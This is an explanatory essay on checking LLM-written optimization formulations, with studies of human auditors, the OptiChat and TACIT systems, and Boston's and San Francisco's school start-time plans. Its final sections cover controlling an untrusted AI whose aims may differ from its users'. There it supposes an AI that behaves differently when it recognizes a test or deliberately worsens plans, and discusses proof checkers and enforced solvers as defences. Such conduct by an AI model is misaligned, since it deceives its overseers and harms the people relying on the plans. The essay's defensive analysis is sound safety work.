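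People with training also misread temporal logic. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman and colleagues studied students and researchers who already knew linear temporal logic, a related language. "x until y" guarantees that y eventually happens, but some participants seemed to think it might never happen. Most errors arose when participants translated English into logic. They did much better at translating logic into English, which is closer to what an auditor does. But the capture-the-flag experiments required people to work out everything the rules together allow, which is harder than understanding each rule.

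Practice may do more than courses to help people understand specifications. Siu and colleagues describe earlier research on Z, another specification language, in which years of experience best predicted whether people interpreted specifications correctly. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly.

### Programmers and rules written by an LLM

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to checking an AI's formulation. They asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, to judge whether assertions written by an LLM were correct. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with a description and an assertion.

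The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 in both cases. More experienced programmers did no better. For example, one function returns the elements two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. Of the programmers who saw its correct assertion, 92% judged it correct, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect version noticed that it could fail when a list contained duplicates.

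None of these experiments used an optimization model, but there are two reasons to expect people to do better with one. The evacuation's constraints are sums of familiar quantities, without the nested time conditions of STL, and the auditor can also look at the solver's plan. A solver searches for the highest value, so it tends to exploit a missing rule, much as the imaginary robot tried to get caught. The faulty formulation produces a plan with only 20 bus trips, and a coordinator who knows how many wheelchair users there are could object to that number without reading any mathematics. Checking the plan helps only when the missing rule affects it, and the evacuation's trip limit doesn't affect the current plan.

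Real models are also much larger than those in these experiments, and people checking them will probably still tend to approve plausible rules. This tendency appeared with two quite different kinds of rule and among both novices and professionals.

### Thousands of constraints and the one that isn't there

*OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) collected 24 optimization models, mostly from public libraries, to test a chatbot that explains them. The models averaged 1,002 variables, 321 constraints and 1,264 data values, and the one with the most constraints had 2,672.

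The code can still be short, because one line can generate many constraints. Suppose each of a bus company's 60 vehicles can make at most one trip at a time. Applying this rule to every vehicle in every quarter-hour of the day produces 5,760 constraints. A reviewer would read the line that generates them. If that line started from the second quarter-hour instead of the first, it would look almost the same but leave out 60 constraints. Abdul Rahman and colleagues mention mishandled indices of this kind among the subtle errors that optimization models are prone to.

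The data need as much attention as the rules. For *It Was a Magical Box*, Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025) interviewed 15 people who build optimization models for hospitals, factories, delivery companies and other organizations. Some estimated they spent 70% of their time cleaning and preparing data. When a result looked odd, they often had to work out whether a constraint or a number in the data had caused it. One consultant had written a separate program to flag data that broke the model's assumptions.

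Missing requirements are common even when experts write the model. An analyst with more than ten years' experience told Lawless and colleagues that "99% of the time, something was not included in the model" from the customer's point of view. The customer would look at a plan, say part of it was impossible, and only then mention the rule it broke. The 99% figure is one person's impression, but several others also said showing people a plan revealed missing requirements.

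An audit also takes time. Programmers spent an average of 123 seconds on a faulty assertion when they correctly rejected it and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted it. At two minutes each, 321 constraints would take almost 11 hours. Reading only the code that generates them is much faster. The experts who wrote plain-language descriptions of OptiChat's test models most often estimated that they spent 18 to 40 minutes per model, though they were describing the models and not looking for mistakes. A school district could easily spend an hour reviewing next year's timetable, but nobody could spend that long on each decision by an agent that replans deliveries every few minutes.

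### Making an omission visible

A reader may overlook a missing line but will notice an empty cell in a table. An agent can therefore keep a list of requirements, each linked to its source and to the constraint that enforces it. For the faulty evacuation plan of 20 bus trips and 30 van trips, the list might look like this:

| Requirement | Source | Constraint | This plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within the fuel supply | Depot records | 3*b* + *v* ≤ 90 | 90 of 90 units used |
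| Stay within the available trip slots | Dispatcher | *b* + *v* ≤ 50 | 50 of 50 slots used |
| Carry everyone who uses a wheelchair | Register of residents | None | Not checked |

Kaufman and colleagues found some indirect support for this approach when they asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging assertions. The easier assertions were mostly ones whose parts people could match one by one with the description. But the list has to come from the request and the people who know the job, because a list the LLM derives from its own formulation will also be missing the row about wheelchairs.

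The last column also shows which constraints are binding. Someone who has run evacuations before may expect a shortage of wheelchair places to be the main difficulty, and would wonder why only fuel and trip slots limit this plan. Shadow prices can reveal wrong numbers too. If the report listed the shadow price of fuel as 200 people per unit instead of 20, the coordinator could guess that someone had added a zero to the van's capacity.

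People can check the formulation on small test cases whose answers they can work out themselves. Suppose a village has 10 units of fuel, 10 trip slots and enough wheelchair users to need two bus trips. The best plan is two bus trips and four van trips, which move 140 people. Without a bus minimum in the formulation, the solver would return ten van trips and no bus trips, with a reported total of 200 people. Some interviewees in *It Was a Magical Box* worked similarly, starting with toy problems and adding one constraint at a time to see whether the plan changed as they expected.

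Gurobi's *Testing*, a guide for people who use LLMs to write models for its solver, suggests trying a few special plans:

- **A plan with zero for every variable.** For the evacuation, this means running no trips. A correct formulation rejects it because 25 bus trips are compulsory, but the faulty one accepts it.
- **A plan with every variable at its highest or lowest allowed value.** The objective should move in the expected direction, and if the plan is infeasible, there should be a sensible reason.
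- **A plan that is known to work.** If last year's successful evacuation turns out to be infeasible with last year's data, a constraint is probably too strict or a number is wrong.

These tests need little mathematics, but someone has to know what the answer should be, as the coordinator does here. The guide also recommends charts, since users who are new to optimization may struggle to review an LLM's formulation. For example, a map showing which wheelchair users no bus will collect would be easier to understand than a list of constraints.

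### Asking "why not?"

OptiChat lets people ask questions in ordinary language about an optimization model that an expert has coded. One LLM agent describes each part of the model in words, and another decides how to handle each question. For most questions, an LLM chooses one of four ready-made functions and fills in the details. For "why not" questions, it writes the user's alternative as a new constraint, and the solver runs again. A final agent explains the result.

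Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues tested the system on 172 questions that 29 people with optimization experience helped write. The table lists questions a coordinator might ask and shows how often the system answered correctly with two OpenAI models from 2025.

| Type of question | Example | How OptiChat finds the answer | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing | How much more fuel do we need for a plan to exist? | Finds the smallest change that makes the problem feasible | 89.7% | 89.7% |
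| Retrieval | How many van trips are there? | Looks up the value | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Sensitivity | Does the result depend much on fuel? | Reads the shadow price | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| What-if | What if we had 100 units of fuel? | Changes the number and solves again | 84.6% | 87.2% |
| Why-not | Why not run 25 bus trips? | Adds the alternative as a constraint and solves again | 62.2% | 78.4% |

Without the ready-made functions, the LLMs had to write all the code themselves, and neither answered a single sensitivity question correctly. The functions also prevent some misuse. Shadow prices aren't reliable when variables must be whole numbers, as in the evacuation, so OptiChat doesn't report them for such problems and instead prompts the user to name a specific change.

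About two-thirds of o3's mistakes were logic errors, in which the code ran but did not represent what the user had asked. A user who can't read the code has little chance of noticing these errors.

The evaluation measured whether OptiChat's answers were correct, not whether practitioners understood their models better. Experts had written the models, so the evaluation also didn't show whether OptiChat helps people discover that a model is wrong.

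Suppose the evacuation formulation leaves out the minimum of 25 bus trips, and the coordinator asks why the plan doesn't include that many. OptiChat would answer that 25 trips are possible but would reduce the number of people moved from 1,200 to 1,050. A coordinator who remembers that 25 trips are compulsory would realize that the rule is missing. Another might take the answer as a good reason to run fewer buses.

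The coordinator would learn more by asking about a plan that should be impossible, such as one with no buses. With the correct formulation, OptiChat would answer that no such plan exists. With the faulty one, it would answer that 50 van trips can move 1,000 people, and the coordinator would immediately see that the formulation ignores wheelchairs.

### The solver's result and the summary

In one of OptiChat's example conversations, a manager asks why a company should build two expensive recovery centres for returned products instead of one. OptiChat replies that no feasible plan has only one centre, and adds that a single centre might not have enough capacity. The solver had shown only that one centre was infeasible. The capacity explanation came from the LLM, and confirming it would have required another step, such as computing which constraints conflict.

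A certificate covers the solver's result but not the prose an LLM writes about it. OptiChat's last agent is instructed to summarize the technical results because the user can't see them. Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues saw no invented results in these summaries when the system had chosen the right function and inputs. But for four of the five question types, their automatic scoring checked only that choice, not the wording of the answer.

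The safest way to report a figure or a verdict is to have an ordinary program copy it from the solver's output. If the solver stopped early on the evacuation, the program could print:

```
Status         time limit reached, optimality not proved
People moved   990
Upper bound    1,050
Bus trips      27
Van trips      9
```

The LLM could then comment below this block but not change it. The program should look up each number by its variable name, so it can't swap the two trip counts.

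Descriptions of the constraints need similar care, because an LLM could write that a plan "provides for wheelchair users" when no constraint does. Incomplete descriptions can also mislead. In the experiment with Python programmers, explanations of the assertions did not improve accuracy overall. When an explanation left out part of the assertion, programmers did significantly worse than with a complete one, yet they were more confident than with no explanation. Showing each formula next to its description at least lets a modeller compare the two.

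### Do people defer to an "optimal" answer?

There is little direct evidence on this. None of these experiments showed people the same flawed plan with and without the label "optimal", which would be a clean test. The closest work is *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction* (Liu, Marriott and colleagues, 2022), which reports two controlled studies of how people judge an optimization system. Showing participants intermediate solutions while the system worked could lead them to trust it too much. Participants who could change the solution themselves developed trust that better matched the system's quality. For the evacuation, this suggests a coordinator would learn more by replacing a few bus trips with van trips and seeing what happens than by watching the solver's progress.

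Practitioners describe both too much trust and too little. In a study by Lawless and colleagues, an optimization consultant worried that people without training would use AI-built models and not notice wrong answers. A data scientist in the same study said that stakeholders who are left behind during a project have "zero trust in the model". Managers may also reject a good plan because it differs from what they normally do, which is partly why OptiChat answers "why not" questions. Its developers present the recovery-centre conversation as a way to convince such managers. But if someone had entered the wrong capacity for a centre, the same conversation could have convinced managers to pay for a centre they didn't need.

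### Who can check what

A modeller can check whether each constraint matches its description, whether the code covers every vehicle and hour, and whether the units agree. But they usually can't tell from the formulation alone that a requirement is missing, because they may never have heard of it.

Domain experts, such as dispatchers or head nurses, can supply a missing requirement and spot an implausible number. They do this best when they have a concrete plan to look at. A software engineer who had worked on school schedules told Lawless and colleagues that showing people a proposed solution was "kind of the best way" to get them to look at it critically.

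The school timetabling study by Drossman and colleagues shows why neither a modeller nor a transport manager could audit the solver's input alone. The model is meant to reduce transportation costs, which it approximates by the largest number of students who start school at the same time. A modeller would see this approximation in the objective but wouldn't know whether it tracks the district's real bus costs. A transport manager could judge that, but only if someone explained the approximation.

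Members of the public can check how a plan treats them, and they sometimes know things nobody else in the process does. A parent is unlikely to audit the solver's objective, but can see that a school would start at 7:50 and explain why that doesn't work for their child. In the evacuation, a wheelchair user who asks which bus is coming may be the first to discover that the plan has too few buses, if the town shares the plan before the vehicles leave.

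## Who decides what is optimized, and what is left out?

A formulation can match a school district's request line by line, use correct data, and still produce a bad schedule. The request may have left something out, or combined its goals in a way that nobody would have chosen deliberately. A parent who objects to a 7:50 start may therefore not have found any mistake in the formulation.

### Weights and penalties

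A solver optimizes a single number, so when a decision has several goals, someone has to combine them, usually with a weighted sum. In one of Drossman and colleagues' examples, a school principal puts twice as much weight on spreading students across start times, which saves buses, as on keeping schools close to their current times.

Suppose there are two possible schedules, and the lower score wins:

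| | Students in the busiest time slot | Average change in start time | Score, counting single students | Score, counting hundreds of students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule A | 2,400 | 15 minutes | 4,815 | 63 |
| Schedule B | 2,100 | 35 minutes | 4,235 | 77 |

Schedule B wins if the formulation counts students one by one (2 × 2,100 + 35 = 4,235), and schedule A wins if it counts them in hundreds (2 × 24 + 15 = 63). Both formulations match the request, because "twice the weight" has no definite meaning until someone picks the units. It would be clearer to ask the principal how many minutes of average change they would accept to move 100 students out of the busiest slot. The first formulation assumes 200 minutes and the second assumes two.

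If a penalty replaces a firm limit, the solver can return a plan that breaks the limit. Suppose the town drops the minimum of 25 bus trips from the evacuation problem and instead subtracts 20 from the score for each bus trip below 25. The correct plan still scores 1,050. A plan with 20 bus trips and 30 van trips moves 1,200 people and loses 100 to the penalty, so it scores 1,100 and the solver returns it instead.

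For each bus trip cut below the minimum, the town can move 30 more people. That gain is the minimum's shadow price, so the penalty per missing trip must exceed 30 to work. With a penalty of 40, the faulty plan scores 1,000 and loses. But if the town later gets vans that carry 30 people, each missing bus trip lets it move 60 more people, and a penalty of 40 no longer protects the wheelchair users.

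Penalties make sense when a limit is negotiable. *TACIT* (Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery company that adds a penalty for every route over a certain length. That is reasonable if a long route means paying overtime, but not if it means a driver exceeds the legal working hours.

### Why the solver exploits omissions

If the formulation leaves out something people value, losing it carries no penalty, so the solver will sacrifice it for even a tiny gain in something the formulation counts. The optimal plan is therefore less likely to preserve it than a plan chosen at random.

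An average can hide how unevenly changes are shared. If ten schools change their start times by an average of 13.5 minutes, each might move by about that much, or one might move from 9:30 to 7:15 while the other nine stay the same. If the formulation counts only buses and the average change, the solver will return the second schedule if it saves one more bus. A person drawing up the timetable would probably hesitate to choose it, even without a written rule against it. *Incorporating Equity into the School Bus Scheduling Problem* (2018) describes a district that preferred schedules with small changes, shared fairly.

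### Boston's plan for school start times

Many districts stagger start times so that one bus can serve several schools. Changing the times therefore affects the bus budget, and the effect is hard to calculate. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) say in *From School Buses to Start Times* that districts often resort to ad hoc methods, which can be expensive and unfair.

The three researchers, then at MIT, won a 2017 contest to improve Boston's bus routes, then helped the district plan new school start times. Their tool looked for schedules on the "efficiency frontier", where doing better on one goal means doing worse on another. Community feedback determined the goals, according to INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*. The district wanted high schools to start later, elementary schools to finish earlier, and good start times to be shared more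 equally among racial groups. It also wanted to prioritize students with special needs and save money.

By these measures, the plan did well. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) reports that about 54% of students in each major racial and ethnic group would have started school between 8 and 9 a.m. Under the old schedule, white students had the highest share, at 39%. The plan could also have saved up to $15 million.

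The Boston Public Schools plan would have changed 84% of start times, moving some elementary schools from 9:30 to 7:15. Some parents faced three different bus schedules for their children. More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the plan, and the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew it on 22 December 2017, the same month the district had released it. In his letter, reprinted in Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he said the changes had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The district kept the new bus routes, which saved $3 million to $5 million a year.

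Part of this disruption was avoidable. Ito writes in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that the team could have added constraints to rule out extreme cases, such as schools that finished at 1:30 p.m. The district had also promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile students, yet the Henderson School was due to open much earlier, and its parents asked why in the Dorchester Reporter's *Parents are pushing back on rescheduled school start times*. This may be because the model treated the promise as a weighted preference, which gains elsewhere could override, rather than as a firm limit.

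Students the plan was supposed to help also objected. A youth programme surveyed about three dozen and found all of them opposed, according to Citizens for Public Schools' *Statement on Boston Public Schools Start Times to Boston School Committee*. Later dismissal could keep teenagers from jobs or from picking up younger siblings.

The sharpest dispute was over fairness. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, the Boston NAACP and two other groups said the plan would move more than two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary students to start times before 8 or after 9. This doesn't contradict the 54% figure, which covers students of all ages. The groups also argued that early dismissal is harder on parents of colour because they more often have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours. The district had measured who got which start time, but not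 how hard it would be for each family to adapt.

### Did the formulation help people argue?

One official said in Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019) that the district could now understand the cost and equity effects of any policy change. The civil rights groups could also object to a specific measure rather than complain about unfairness in general.

Most families had much less information and fewer options. The district's consultation reached about 10,000 people, but The Regulatory Review notes that the district didn't explain well how families' own schedules would change or give them a chance to try the model. After the announcement, the district suggested after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers to other schools. WBUR (2017) reported that rerunning the program to adjust a single school was not one of the options.

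Ito had signed an op-ed against the city's process. After meeting the researchers, he came to think that people would have preferred the new schedule overall if they had understood its goals. In September 2018, nine months after the plan was abandoned, the Boston Globe published an interactive article that let readers see how the goals trade off against one another. Better explanation might not have saved the plan, because any fairer schedule would have taken good start times from some families, who might still have opposed it even if they understood the trade-off.

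### San Francisco's second attempt

Delarue, Martin and Zhen Lian tried a different approach in San Francisco. They replaced Boston's detailed calculation of bus costs with a simple approximation, which cut the time to produce a schedule from 30 minutes to tens of seconds. The program then narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand schedules with acceptable costs. Officials ticked boxes in a Google spreadsheet to add constraints and see the best remaining options. Delarue told UVA Darden, his business school, that the team wanted "good enough" solutions, not necessarily the best ones.

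This approach no longer guaranteed an optimal schedule, but it let officials discover what they wanted by comparing real alternatives. The schedule they chose also gave many neighboring elementary schools the same end time, so that teachers could train together. According to *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, the district changed the times of all 133 schools in 2021 and saved more than $5 million a year.

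According to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a majority of the elementary school families and staff who took part in a later survey approved. But in Georgia Tech's analysis of 6,304 responses, average satisfaction was 3.41 among Asian families, 3.24 among white families and 2.98 among African American families.

The spreadsheet only partly explains the better reception. A new state law required later starts for older students, so the district could not keep the old schedule. Schools were also teaching online when the district planned the change, so families had to set up new routines anyway.

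### Finding out what one person wants

The San Francisco tool took a team of specialists to build. Drossman and colleagues used simulated conversations about ten of the district's schools to test whether an LLM agent could find out what people want without such a team.

Each simulated stakeholder had a scoring rule with three parts: the start time of one particular school, a limit on the number of students in the busiest slot, and a limit on the average change. The researchers wrote 109 such rules and combined each with two ways of speaking (vague or precise) and two kinds of feedback on proposed schedules, which produced 436 stakeholders. Each stakeholder played a principal, parent, administrator or transport coordinator and kept the rule secret, but could make remarks like "Drop-off before 8 is tough for our family." A conversation succeeded if it reached a schedule with the highest possible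 score.

Four versions of the agent, all using GPT-4.1, differed in how much structure they had:

| Agent | Conversations that found a best schedule |
|---|---|
| Writes its own code, with no information about the schools | 31.4% |
| Also has a description of the problem and a basic formulation | 50.2% |
| Also gets the solver's results as a readable schedule | 54.8% |
| Changes the formulation only through four fixed tools | 65.1% |

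When the last agent had a single exchange, telling stakeholders to share everything at once raised its success rate from 17% to only 26.3%. Stakeholders often noticed a concern only after seeing a proposal. For instance, one might ask for a later start and then object to how many students would start at the same time. Success rates were also higher with stakeholders who spoke precisely (73.4%) than with those who spoke vaguely (56.9%).

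The fixed tools also prevented a serious mistake. When the principal of Everett Middle School asked for a later start, an agent that wrote its own code offered to see what would happen if some schools had no start time. The principal agreed, and the agent exempted a school called McCoppin from the rule that every school must have a start time. The agent with fixed tools couldn't remove that rule. It reported that Everett couldn't start at 9:30 while the average change stayed below 16 minutes, and asked which of the two mattered more.

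Fixed tools also limit what people can ask for. These four tools could set or forbid a school's start time, change the weights of the two general goals, cap either goal, and undo earlier changes. None could add a general rule that siblings at different schools should have similar hours, even though differences in siblings' hours were one of the main complaints in Boston.

The study also measures success separately for each stakeholder. The Everett principal's conversation succeeds if it finds the best schedule for that principal, even if that schedule is the worst one for a parent at McCoppin. An agent could do this perfectly for all 436 stakeholders, and someone would still have to choose among many incompatible schedules for the district.

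### Learning rules from corrections

When a plan breaks an unstated rule, people often correct it by hand. TACIT, a system from MIT and Microsoft, uses such corrections to repair the formulation.

Bouscary and colleagues illustrate the problem with a manufacturer that makes *x* motors and *y* machines. Each machine needs a motor, but the formulation leaves this out:

```
maximize    2x + 5y
subject to  2x + 3y ≤ 10     production capacity
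             x +  y ≤ 4      handling
             x, y are whole numbers, zero or more
```

The solver plans three machines and no motors, for a value of 15. A manager changes this to two of each, which is worth 14. The missing rule is *x* ≥ *y*, but other changes to the formulation would explain the correction equally well. They give different plans once the factory grows, for example to a production capacity of 15 and a handling limit of 6:

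| Repair | Plan at the original capacity | Plan at the larger capacity |
|---|---|---|
| At least as many motors as machines | 2 motors, 2 machines | 3 motors, 3 machines |
| At most two machines | 2 motors, 2 machines | 4 motors, 2 machines |
| A motor is worth 3 instead of 2 | 2 motors, 2 machines | 0 motors, 5 machines |

The correction alone can't show which repair is right. It takes someone, or something, that knows that machines contain motors.

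TACIT gets this knowledge from an LLM and the numbers from optimization. In one approach, a solver looks for a constraint that allows all the corrected plans but excludes some of the rejected ones. It might find 0.98*a* + 1.03*b* − 1.01*c* ≤ 0.97, which the LLM would round to *a* + *b* − *c* ≤ 1 and perhaps extend to similar variables. In the other, the LLM suggests what kind of rule is missing, such as a penalty for long routes, and optimization sets the numbers. The system keeps a change if the new formulation is better at ranking the corrected plans above the rejected ones.

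The researchers tested TACIT on 38 faulty formulations, each with 128 examples pairing a plan with the version the user wanted. A repair counted as a success if its plans were feasible and within 1% of the best value on all 256 new test cases. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 64.2% of runs succeeded, compared with 46.8% when the LLM worked without the optimization steps. The headline figure of 78.9% is the share of formulations that TACIT repaired in at least one of five runs. In practice, a user would need a way to tell which of the five runs had succeeded.

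The corrections came from a known correct formulation, so they were consistent. When the researchers allowed corrections up to 5% worse than the best plan, the success rate fell by only 4.8 percentage points. Real managers may also override a plan out of habit, or because one customer complains loudly. TACIT could turn either into a rule, but it writes the rule as an explicit constraint or term in the objective, so people can read and reject it.

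The choice of whose corrections to count would matter even more for a public decision. The Regulatory Review reports that most of the critics at a Boston school committee meeting came from wealthier parts of the city. A system that learned from their objections would have learned to protect their school start times.

### Which decisions suit a solver

Staff rosters suit a solver well. A hospital draws up a new one every few weeks, so a nurse who gets an unworkable shift can report it and the hospital can add a rule before the next roster. Labour law and contracts already set many of the constraints, and anyone can count the uncovered shifts. A bad roster can do harm, but usually for a limited time.

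Power dispatch, or deciding how much electricity each plant should generate, has similar advantages. Grid operators do it many times a day, and they know the limits on plants and power lines and the cost of each unit of electricity. But someone outside the solver still has to decide how much to spend to avoid a blackout and whether to count pollution as a cost.

When people disagree about the goals, a solver can show what each choice would sacrifice, but it can't settle the disagreement. *Optimization Meets Participation*, a paper on San Francisco's school zones, says that the ideal constraints often can't all be met at once. People then have to decide which to relax, and they may not agree.

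A solver also can't choose an option that has no variable. The shadow price shows the evacuation coordinator that fuel is scarce, but without a variable for trains, the solver will never return a plan that uses one. Asking people for their preferences doesn't necessarily help if they can only choose from a list. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues this about San Francisco's school assignment system, in which families rank the schools they want.

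A plan can also fail because opponents react to it. Suppose one guard has to protect two warehouses, with goods worth $90,000 and $60,000. If the guard always watches the more valuable one, a thief who notices will take $60,000 from the other. If the guard picks at random and watches the more valuable one 60% of the time, the thief can expect to take only $36,000 on average from either. A linear program can calculate the 60%, but only because the thief's options and their values are known. If bribing the guard was not included as an option, the schedule doesn't protect against it.

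### Planning for uncertain numbers

Uncertainty about the data is easier to handle. Suppose heavy traffic would raise a bus trip's fuel use from 3 units to 3.5. The 25 bus trips would then need 87.5 of the 90 units, leaving enough for two van trips instead of 15. The town has to tell residents in advance whether a van will come, and it gives leaving one person waiting for a van three times the weight of moving one more person.

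Stochastic optimization gives each possibility a probability and looks for the plan with the best average result. Each van promised beyond the first two moves 20 people on a normal day and leaves 20 people waiting in heavy traffic. If *p* is the probability of heavy traffic, its average value is

```
20 × (1 − p) − 60 × p  =  20 − 80p
```

This is positive if *p*, the chance of heavy traffic, is below 25%. At 20%, the town should promise 15 vans, and at 30%, only two. A modest error in the forecast can therefore change the plan greatly, and so can a different view of how bad it is to leave people waiting.

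Robust optimization looks for the plan that does best in the worst case, given a list or range of possible conditions. It needs no probabilities. Here the robust plan is to promise two vans, which moves 790 people whatever the traffic. On a normal day, that is 260 fewer than the town could have moved. Widening the range makes the plan safer but usually reduces what it achieves. Boston's bus planners used a simple form of this caution. Martin told Connecticut Public (2017) that they started from average traffic and added some slack in case things went wrong.

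Both methods deal only with the uncertainties someone has put into the formulation. If the town considers heavy traffic but not a closed bridge, a plan that is optimal on average or in the worst case may still send every bus across that bridge.

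## What does the arrangement protect against if the AI itself is not trusted?

An AI might drop the wheelchair constraint by accident. It could also have aims that differ from its user's, meaning that its choices consistently favour some outcome nobody asked for. Training might produce such aims unintentionally, and people might not notice them in the AI's everyday behaviour. This section calls an AI "untrusted" when nobody can rule out that it has such aims.

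Most of the evidence on catching misformulations comes from mistakes that LLMs made by accident or that a program inserted, so it is weak evidence about catching errors that an AI has a reason to make. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) raises a similar concern about testing in general, because an AI might recognize a test and behave differently during it. Proofs don't have this problem, because their validity doesn't depend on the aims of the AI that found them.

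### A small checker for a powerful system

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, base a whole safety strategy on this property of proofs. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. However intelligent an AI is, it can't prove a false theorem or do something that is provably impossible.
2. Proofs can be very hard to find but are easy to check. A checker for Metamath, a language that can express all of mainstream mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python.
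3. People can therefore let an untrusted AI write a program and the proof that it is safe, as long as the AI doesn't write the checker.
4. Secure hardware can refuse to run any program that lacks a valid proof.

People would still write the specification (the formal statement of what "safe" means) with help from AI. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the scheme to physical devices such as drones and DNA synthesizers, and think it would be worth a very large expense.

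They also argue that only proofs can guarantee control. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. This is a good reason to want proofs against a capable adversary. But the argument is about a formal model of the computer, so it doesn't show that a proof will hold for the physical machine.

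Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, call the broader approach "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts, and they rank the possible versions of each by how much safety it would provide:

| Part | In the evacuation | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model: how actions affect the world | A bus trip uses 3 units of fuel and moves 30 people | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model that experts in the field have fully audited |
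| Specification: which effects are acceptable | At least 25 trips are by bus | Rules in ordinary language that an AI interprets | Formal rules that people have audited part by part |
| Verifier: evidence that the AI's output meets the specification | Arithmetic on the proposed plan | A standard set of tests | A proof that people can read and check |

A solver's formulation contains the first two parts. Separating them helps show who should supply each. For example, a mechanic can say how much fuel a bus uses, but the town has to set the rule that nobody who uses a wheelchair may be left behind.

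If a checked plan still breaks a rule in practice, the world model was wrong, the checker was faulty, or someone carried out a different plan. None of these depends on the AI's aims, so a small checker can limit what a much more capable system does, provided the AI had no control over the model, the checker or the execution. The arrangement also doesn't protect against harm that breaks none of the written rules.

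The guarantee can be a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps is then safe in reality with probability at least

```
(1 − ε)ⁿ
```

If ε is 0.1%, the figure is 99% for 10 steps, 90% for 100 and 37% for 1,000. This is one reason to approve short plans and check again before continuing.

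The value of ε has to hold for the plans the AI chooses. An AI that searches widely may settle on unusual plans, for which the model is less accurate than it is on average. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, similarly concludes that accurate predictions alone don't show that a world model is safe to use.

### What the AI still decides

Even with a perfect checker, an AI that handles the whole process from request to action makes many choices that no proof covers. People can limit the AI's discretion in each one, but doing so has drawbacks.

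An assistant that treats the solver as one tool among many can choose to answer without it. The safeguard is to enforce the use of the solver in the system that acts on the decision. The town's dispatch system could refuse any evacuation order that doesn't come with a checked plan, so the AI would no longer have that choice. The town would then need a formulation for every decision of this kind, including urgent ones and ones that are hard to express in numbers. It would also need an emergency procedure for when the checker is down, with a named person in charge. The rule covers only what passes through the dispatch system, so if the AI can also send emails or change other software, those actions need their own limits.

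The AI has the most discretion over the formulation, because whoever writes the constraints and the objective largely determines the plan. The main safeguard is to have someone else write the requirements. The town's emergency planners could write a fixed core, containing the objective, the fuel limit, the trip limit and the bus minimum, and allow the AI only to add constraints. Adding a constraint can only rule out plans, so every plan would still meet the planners' requirements.

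The AI could still make the plan worse, for instance by adding an unnecessary limit of 10 van trips. Solving the core alone would show that this limit reduces the plan by 60 places, and the town could ask for a justification.

Writing the core takes specialists' time, and it will still lack any requirement the planners forget. An untrusted AI can help without making the final decision. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could criticize proposed specifications or find cases where two of them differ. People can judge each example on its merits, whatever the AI's motives. But if the AI reports no problems, that is not evidence that there are none.

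**Which data go in.** The same constraint, 3*b* + *v* ≤ `FuelLimit`, allows very different plans depending on the value of `FuelLimit`. An ordinary program can read that value from the depot's records and the wheelchair count from the register of residents, so that the AI uses only the names of these quantities. Someone has to build and maintain these connections. At the bottling plant where Microsoft tested OptiMind, this was harder than formulating the problem. Errors in the records would also go straight into the plan. Some quantities, such as tomorrow's traffic, have no record, so a person or a separate forecasting system has to supply them.

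A solver gives more protection than a simple check when the AI is choosing among acceptable plans. In the evacuation, 51 combinations of bus and van trips meet all the constraints, and a checker that tests only the constraints would let the AI pick any of them. Requiring that at least 1,000 people be moved would leave five combinations, and requiring a proof of optimality would leave one.

Even then, several plans may tie for best. Suppose the district has a north and a south side, each with more than enough people to fill all 15 vans. The vans can be divided between the two sides in 16 ways, and every division moves 1,050 people. A fixed rule for breaking ties removes this choice. The town could split the vans as evenly as possible and toss a coin in public for the odd one. It could also run the solver a second time, keeping the total at 1,050 and minimizing the longest wait, but this takes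 more computing time and someone has to choose the second objective. If the town accepts plans slightly below the best, the rule must also cover near-ties. For example, three combinations of bus and van trips are within 3% of the optimum.

Demanding the best plan, however, makes the solver exploit gaps in the formulation. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want safety specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so there is no pressure to keep optimizing. "Move at least 1,000 people" is such a rule, but it gives an untrusted AI more plans to choose from. Which approach is safer depends on whether the town faces more risk from gaps in its formulation or from the AI's choice among acceptable plans.

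The solver's result has no effect until someone acts on it. The dispatch system can take its orders directly from the plan that the checker approved, so that the AI can't retype or adjust them, and an ordinary program can report the result to the coordinator. This makes the arrangement less flexible. If a bus breaks down, the AI can't simply send two vans instead, because the new plan has to pass the check first.

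Dalrymple and colleagues add a monitor that looks for signs that the world model is wrong, such as buses using more fuel than expected. They also add a simple backup system that can take over, because stopping halfway can be dangerous, for example in a moving car or during an evacuation.

All of these safeguards transfer work from the AI to people or to ordinary programs. A delivery company that makes the same kind of decision every day can spread that work over thousands of plans. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a similar benefit for AI safety in general, since verifying new AI systems against existing specifications could take fairly little effort. A town that evacuates a district once in twenty years would get much less use out of the same work, though it could prepare the formulation before an emergency.

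### The critics' case

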